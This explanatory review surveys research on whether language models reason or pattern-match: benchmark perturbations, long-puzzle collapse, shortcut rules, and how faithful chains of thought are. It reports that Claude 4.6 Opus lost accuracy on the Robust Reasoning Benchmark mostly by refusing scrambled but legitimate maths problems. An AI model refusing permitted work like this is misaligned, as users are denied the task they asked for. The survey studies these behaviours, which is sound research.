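The statistical re-analysis did not cover the questions with irrelevant clauses or any of OpenAI's models, so it doesn't apply to GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1%. An informal replication in 2026 tested the effect of such clauses on Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o current in 2024. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of the results were usable. On the full set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in Apple's experiment.

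The replicators then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause really was irrelevant, and it passed only 117 of the 945. On those 117 questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero, even for GPT-4o. They conclude that the models had been making a reasonable guess, since someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may want those left out.

The replication has several weaknesses. A language model wrote its clauses, which may differ from Apple's. With 117 questions, the margin of error on a score of 95% is about 4 points either way, so the test could have missed a small drop, though not one of 30 points. Claude Opus also audited the clauses, and the two auditors often disagreed. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drops were indistinguishable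 from zero with either auditor's selection.

Another worry is that both auditors were language models. If the same clauses mislead the auditor and the models under test, the auditor will call those clauses ambiguous and remove the questions that would have exposed the fault. Some of the auditor's decisions look like this mistake. It rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which a careful reader would ignore, but kept one about unpaid leave in an earlier month. One of Apple's published examples is as unambiguous as the €12 one. The question is what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, with the added remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but the reasoning model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports.

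So ambiguity probably explains much of the famous drop, but nobody can say how much without Apple's questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 problems, using only sentences that passed a check by a language model. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the added sentences well. Fragility to this kind of distractor therefore depends heavily on the model.

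### Other tests that find fragility

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) avoids both problems with GSM-Symbolic. Its question gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters, neither above seven, and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer, but mentioning it doesn't make the question ambiguous. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers and asked each version at least 30 times.

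GPT-4o did best on average, at 59%, and most models stayed below 40%. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. Forgetting to count Alice doesn't explain this gap, because a model that made that mistake would be wrong on every version. It is hard to see how a model following any procedure for the problem could succeed or fail depending on whether Alice has, say, three sisters or four. The models could read the question and add one, since they did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer.

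Reasoning models did better, but some still failed often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced school mathematics, but 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends, with wording added to remove ambiguity. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning text scored 94.3% and 0.3% on the same two tests. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and averaged above 70% across the friends version and two harder ones. The article appeared in January 2026, but all the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and its problems all come from a few closely related templates.

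*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model can no longer pick the option it associates with the question and has to rule out all the others. On MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%, GPT-4o's from 84% to 58% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40%. Across datasets, models lost between 10% and 93% of their correct answers. The average loss was larger on MMLU (57%) than on a private set of university-entrance questions (50%), which fits the idea that models had memorized some of the public questions.

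Part of the drop in accuracy comes from models avoiding the new option, "none of the others". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In real exams this option is common but seldom right, and a model that has learned this will avoid it. That is a kind of pattern completion, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't work out the original answer.

The replacement can also produce faulty questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to 100 medical exam questions, and a clinician judged "None of the other answers" to be correct in only 68. On those 68, with step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. So faulty questions don't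 explain the whole effect. In a later article on 16 models, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco again found much smaller drops in models trained for reasoning, while model size was a poor predictor of the drop. None of the models named in these studies is newer than early 2025.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of school questions as well as their names and numbers. All 14 model configurations it tested did significantly worse on the rewritten questions, including the 2025 frontier models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5. A drop is harder to interpret here because changing a question's meaning may also make it more difficult.

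The Robust Reasoning Benchmark is the main evidence on the frontier models of early 2026, besides the informal replication. Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of AIME competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, weaving two problems together letter by letter, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo each transformation. Averaged over all 13, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer; the researchers suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Open-weight models did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%.

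Unscrambling the text is a separate task from solving the problem, and it is awkward for a system that reads tokens instead of letters. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran horizontally across the grid and 65% when it ran vertically, although the mathematics was identical. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, so some failures may have occurred because the model ran out of tokens.

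A second experiment by Golikov and colleagues avoids the unscrambling problem. They gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and graded only the last, whose meaning doesn't depend on the others. Yet all the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on it, while the proprietary models were less affected. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's working on the earlier problems, which stays in the input and continues to draw some of the network's attention.

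### What a failure rules out

When a change is harmless, a large and repeatable drop shows that the model has no procedure it applies reliably to that kind of question. GPT-4's results on the Alice problem meet this standard. But GPT-4 may have had a sound method that it used only sometimes, since Nezhurina and colleagues found fully correct reasoning in some of its responses. The drop can also depend on the prompt. Eight models had a statistically significant drop on GSM-Symbolic, but for five of them the drop was no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried. A failure is therefore evidence about a model under particular conditions, and a result from 2024 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

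Passing is harder to interpret because, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns, memorization can also produce correct answers. A model that had memorized a template with gaps for names and numbers would pass a test that changes only those. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a model that behaved much like this. After training on versions of the Alice problem, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of them, and it did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But it still did badly on a closely related problem featuring both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern without being trained by the researchers. The researchers suspect that the problem had leaked into its training data, but they couldn't inspect the data to check.

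Changes that *should* affect the answer can expose such templates. For example, a model that had learned to add one whenever a question mentions Alice's sisters would pass every version of the original problem, whatever the numbers. But if the question asked how many sisters Alice's *sister* has, the model would still answer M + 1, when the right answer is M. Golsefid tried a more drastic change by giving questions an impossible premise, so that the right response was to say they had no answer. All four models in the study, including the reasoning model o4-mini, did poorly and tended to calculate a number anyway, although they reliably detected when essential information was missing.

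Each new question of this kind eliminates some of the methods a model might be using. But a slightly longer list of rules, with separate rules for brothers and sisters, will always fit the answers collected so far. For this reason, Długosz and colleagues say that confirming their explanations would require experiments on the models' internal workings.

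## What happens on problems longer or stranger than the training data?

Someone who can carry when adding 47 and 38 can also add fifty-digit numbers, and can learn to add in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Researchers have tested language models for this kind of generality with problems that are longer than usual or follow unfamiliar rules, because changing the names and numbers in a school question doesn't test it. The models often fail, and the main dispute is whether they lack a procedure or have one but carry it out imperfectly.

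### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 47 + 38, the right column is 7 + 8, which makes one nine with six left over, so the last digit is 6 and the 1 carries. The left column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks. The models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The models also worked with programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They judged whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places, and drew conclusions from premises that contradicted common sense. On most of the altered tasks the models did better than chance, but they did consistently and substantially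 worse than on the ordinary versions.

A model could fail because it misread the instructions, so Wu and colleagues paired each task with an easier question that also depends on the new rules. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 30 has at least taken the new base into account.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some abstract skill but also rely on procedures tied to the usual conditions. Such a procedure could still be a general method for ordinary addition. In base 9, every single-digit sum of nine or more is written differently, so a person who adds reliably in base 10 would also be slower and make more mistakes at first. Base 9 tests whether a system can adapt its procedure when one assumption changes, and most people don't mean that when they say someone can add.

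### Models trained on a known set of problems

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly which problems were new to the models. The models learned two operations: rot-13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and a shift that moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

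On combinations from the training set, the models got every step and every answer right. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, two shifts in a row. It wrote the steps correctly every time but gave the right answer only 0.01% of the time, even though it had practised the shift in other combinations. In another test, a model learned the operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. It got every answer right but wrote all the steps wrong. APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order, so the model could follow the order it had learned and still reach the right answer.

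Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected error on test problems, and the first term on the right is the average error on n training examples. B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 to 1. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the expected test error, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so the inequality holds whether or not the model has learned the general procedure.

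The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. An obvious objection is that the models trained from scratch were small, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also further trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and report the same pattern across sizes.

The narrowness of the training is a more serious problem. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations combine freely. The models in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* trained on many combinations and did learn to recombine familiar operations. Zhao and colleagues' own models also learned quickly when the missing kind of problem made up as little as 0.015% of further training data. Their failure therefore shows that a model can learn to write steps without learning to recombine them, but not that a model trained on far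 more varied text must have the same weakness.

### Puzzles of rising size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

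The researchers used software to check every move, and ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size with up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though most were well below the token limit. Models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

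Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as confirming that even reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for failing to solve these puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, nearly all succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

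In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but defended their conclusion. Models began to fail at seven or eight discs. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the answer for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit would allow 12 or 13 discs. Models also tended to make their first wrong move early, within about the first 100 moves when there were ten discs. The token limit therefore doesn't explain the failures. Lawsen's experiment with programs doesn't settle the matter either, because solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could reproduce a solution from memory.

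Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, independently re-tested two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still had difficulty at around eight discs. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, so every actor is always with their own agent. The model had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle on which most of Apple's models had already failed.

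### How small errors add up

Suppose a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of getting through t moves is 0.999ᵗ. For the 1,023 moves that ten discs require, this is about 36%. The table gives the chance of a flawless solution for three levels of accuracy:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
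|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of solving the whole puzzle. If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of success falls from 60% with nine discs to 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 1.7% with twelve. A graph of success against the number of discs appears to show a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

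DeepSeek-R1's results fit this account fairly well. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of the nine-disc puzzles, and nine discs is where Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed. A steady error rate would also explain why the first mistake comes early in a long solution. If one move in a hundred is wrong, the first error comes after about a hundred moves on average, however long the solution is. Asking for a few moves at a time, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did, shortens each answer but doesn't reduce the total number of moves the model must get right.

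Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by having the software always pick DeepSeek-R1's most probable next token. The model then failed at eight discs instead of nine. That rules out sampling as the main cause, but a network can misjudge the best move even when the software picks tokens without randomness. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) labelled ten discs in random order, so that a memorized solution would be useless, and asked models for the first moves. Accuracy fell with the number of moves along the curve expected if small errors accumulate.

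*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution by removing the need to plan or to recall anything from training. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without writing any reasoning, it was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes by the fifteenth.

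If accuracy per step is constant at p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When s is one half, this gives 69 steps for an accuracy of 99% and 693 steps for 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, too small to notice on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same value of s.

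Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns. The models got somewhat worse over time even with a perfect record, and the more errors it contained, the worse the models did on later turns. A model trained to continue text may continue a record full of mistakes by making more of them. Errors in the record also hurt larger models, but not reasoning models. When the models had to do many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four if it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

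A collapse in accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the algorithm, because a model with the right algorithm and a small error rate per move would collapse too. But the same curve would fit a model with partial rules that give the right move 99.9% of the time. Small error rates could also plausibly explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference, since knowing the steps doesn't prevent slips in carrying them out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on moderately complex problems, models sometimes stated the rules correctly and then broke them.

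Accumulated errors cannot explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. To finish 11 moves only one time in ten, a model would have to be wrong on about 19% of moves, and at that rate it would almost never get through 100. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few examples. Lawsen points out that puzzles differ in how hard each move is to find. In the Tower of Hanoi the next move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Both explanations are consistent with the results, and Shojaee and colleagues' explanation would support the critics.

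### Do newer models still fail?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article reports no test that would support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two newer models, though not on Apple's puzzles. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of 10 problems at depth 15, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 of 10. At depth 127 each solved 3 of 100, and at depth 255 GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none. When the models could use software for the calculation, both solved all ten problems at depth 15, and 44 of 50 answers were correct in one of the deeper tests.

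So newer models still collapse on some long problems, even if Bubeck is right about Apple's puzzles. If each level of depth is one step, 3 successes in 100 at depth 127 correspond to an accuracy of about 97.3% per step. At that rate, the expected score is 66% at depth 15, close to Opus's score, and almost 0% at depth 255. Sol would get ten out of ten at depth 15 only about 2% of the time, which suggests that its accuracy per step got worse as the problems got deeper.

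Reasoning models do much better on easier chains. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy collapsed as soon as a problem needed more than one inference. DeepSeek-R1's error rate stayed below 1%, though it rose as the chains got deeper.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve an unfamiliar problem with a rule that works only on that problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

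Researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as tables of numbers, with a digit for each colour, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. In its best setting, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule captured the intended idea. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, as did 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

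In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer, but it would fail on many other rows with an obvious middle. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. It fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

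Finding a rule that fits the examples and applying it to a new case is still reasoning in the everyday sense. The models also saw the colours as numbers, so sorting by number was less strange for them than for a person looking at a picture. Nobody has tested whether people given the same tables would use similar shortcuts. The comparison with people is also incomplete because about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, although the grid did follow from the rule in over 90% of the cases checked.

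The study does show that a high score on these puzzles can overstate how often a model has grasped the intended idea, and that a low score can understate it. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run Python code, it got 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type with ten test grids each, so that a rule that worked once by luck would probably fail on a later grid. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If success on each grid were independent, a model at 63% would solve all ten only 1% of the time, so a score near 24% would mean that it handles some puzzles much more consistently than others. The model could still have the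 right rule for many more than 24% of the puzzles. For example, if it had the right rule for 70% of them and applied it correctly nine times out of ten, it would get 63% of the grids right and solve all ten in about 24% of the puzzles.

### New mathematics

The puzzles in these experiments are simple enough for people to solve. But in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which had been open for decades, in one attempt. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Models have also improved quickly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems maintained by the institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% in July 2025, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected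 version with 43 problems.

These results rule out some simple accounts of what models do. Nobody had published a solution to the unit distance problem, so the model cannot have retrieved one. It is also very unlikely to have just filled a few gaps in a template, because mathematicians who knew the standard methods had failed to solve the problem. The results also count against a strong reading of the mirage study, that written reasoning works only close to the training data. That reading could survive if a proof counted as close whenever each of its steps resembled something in the literature, but most proofs by people would also meet that standard, so the claim would exclude very little.

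A weaker version of the approximate retrieval claim is still defensible. Kambhampati, who called the unit distance result a sign of "wondrous times", can still say that the model combined familiar kinds of step. But if that process can settle open problems, describing it as retrieval no longer helps much in predicting which answers a model can reach. Whether the model is retrieving could still affect how often it is right. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 questions from a workshop, 20 times each. The model solved 44 of them at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were correct. Similarly, we can't tell from one published proof how many other open problems the model tried and failed to solve.

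A model can be good at hard questions but unreliable on long ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 90 of the Leipzig questions correctly in one attempt each, but without tools it solved only 3% of the problems at depth 127. A long calculation requires every step to be right, whereas a proof may depend on a few good ideas, and a model can explore many approaches and abandon the ones that fail.

The unit distance proof also does not show how the model found it. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasoned "like a human would", without a proof checker such as Lean, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with help from another OpenAI model.

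## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Even if OpenAI had published the raw chain of thought behind its unit distance proof, mathematicians might not have learned how the model found it. A chain of thought may or may not be valid reasoning, affect the answer, or describe the computation inside the network. Any of these can be true without the others, as four imaginary ways of adding 47 and 38 show:

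| Inside the model | On the page | Valid? | Affects the answer? | Describes the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 85 by rules of thumb | Carrying steps, then 85 | Yes | No | No |
| Reaches 85 by carrying | Carrying steps, then 85 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gets a column wrong and uses the result | "7 + 8 = 14, carry the 1", then 84 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the extra tokens as room to compute | A row of dots, then 85 | No | Yes | No |

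The text in the top two rows is identical, so readers can't tell them apart from the text alone. The last column concerns faithfulness, which is how closely a stated explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. A proof is sound if every line follows, however the model found it, but faithfulness matters when someone wants to know whether something the model didn't mention influenced its answer.

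### Correct answers after invalid steps

It is hard to score the validity of chains in ordinary language, because the same sentence can often pass as a sound step or a muddled one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. (Kambhampati is one of the authors.) Their training examples included a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had solved each maze. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and scores each one by

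$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from there to the goal. It visits the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Software can replay a written record of these operations, called a trace, and reject it at the first illegal one, such as a visit to a wall.

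After training on 500,000 mazes, a model found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those correct paths came with a valid trace. On harder mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, a model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens found a correct path only 16.2% of the time, and nearly half of those correct paths came after an invalid trace.

The researchers then shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct path but had the trace of an unrelated maze. A model trained on this data solved 83.3% of the mazes, slightly more than the model trained on the right traces. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. The model trained on shuffled traces wrote its own trace for each new maze, but whenever its path was correct, its trace was invalid. The gap between training on shuffled traces and training on the right ones was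 wider in a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops. On one unfamiliar type of maze, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 95.4% and the model trained on the right traces solved 62.1%.

Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of looping mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace length was also a poor guide to how hard the problem was. When the researchers removed the walls, which makes the task trivial, a model solved only 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

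A trace from another maze contains no intermediate results for the maze being solved, so the benefit must come from something else. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment, shuffling a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but shuffling nearly all of them restored it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, makes a similar suggestion.

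These experiments show that intermediate text can be useful without being valid, but they don't show that the steps a chatbot writes have equally little to do with how it reaches its answer. The model trained on shuffled data couldn't learn to solve a maze by following its trace, so it had to learn some other way. A model trained on millions of worked solutions can learn to use the steps, because the steps in those solutions lead to the answers. Valmeekam and colleagues found similar results when they further trained an existing model with eight billion parameters, but they also used maze traces. They accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning that people can read, and argue only that they don't have to.

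Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the chain of thought with meaningless dots. They gave a small transformer lists of digit strings and asked whether any three strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7). On longer lists, the model did badly when it answered at once, but its accuracy reached 100% when a row of dots came between the question and the answer.

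The dots are all the same, but the network computes new activations at each one. The activations at one dot can represent the sum of 01 and 10, and those at the next can represent the sum of 01 and 73. Later layers can then check whether any of these sums has a match in the list. The model learned to do this only when its training also included written chains that split the task into the same independent sums. Chains in which each step depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots. Most human reasoning has that form, so ordinary text may not easily teach a model to use dots this way.

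Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from such filler. Newer models gain a little. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested models on a task that involved adding two facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question.

Written steps can help far more. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answers 8.7% of GSM8K questions correctly when told to give only the answer and 84.6% when told to work step by step. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but extra room to compute probably doesn't explain a gain that large.

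### Steps that make no difference

A chain can matter as a whole even if many of its steps do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured each step's effect by slightly changing the numbers in it and asking the model for its final answer straight away. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

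$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

Here y is the answer the model gives after the full chain, s is the step, C is everything before it, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and has no effect when they are altered. The score is then 0.005. The researchers called steps at or below this level "decorative".

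On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were deleted, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted.

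The method probably undercounts useful steps. The model has to answer immediately after the altered step, so the score misses any influence that step would have had on what the model wrote next. For example, the line "try the theorem of Pythagoras" might determine all the later steps without changing the answer the model would give immediately. Once those steps are written, a reader could delete the line without losing anything, even though the model might never have written them without it. A check that finds no error can also be useful without changing the answer. The researchers describe the score as a probe that cannot capture every causal path.

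### Making a model continue from a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the model keep writing after a step is altered, which captures influence that an immediate answer misses. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" and the altered step has her buy 7, for a total of 12. The model can ignore the change and finish with 8, point out the mistake and correct it, or continue with 12. In the last case, the step was load-bearing, meaning that altering it changed the answer.

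They used three sets of questions: GSM8K, the MMLU exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects. On GSM8K they changed numbers or arithmetic operations. On the other two they changed the argument, for example by inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer, in per cent, with its accuracy on the unaltered questions in brackets:

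| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma still answered nearly every school mathematics question correctly after an error was planted in one of its written steps, so the altered step had little effect on its answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it went wrong ten times as often. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answers depend more on the written steps as the task gets harder for the model.

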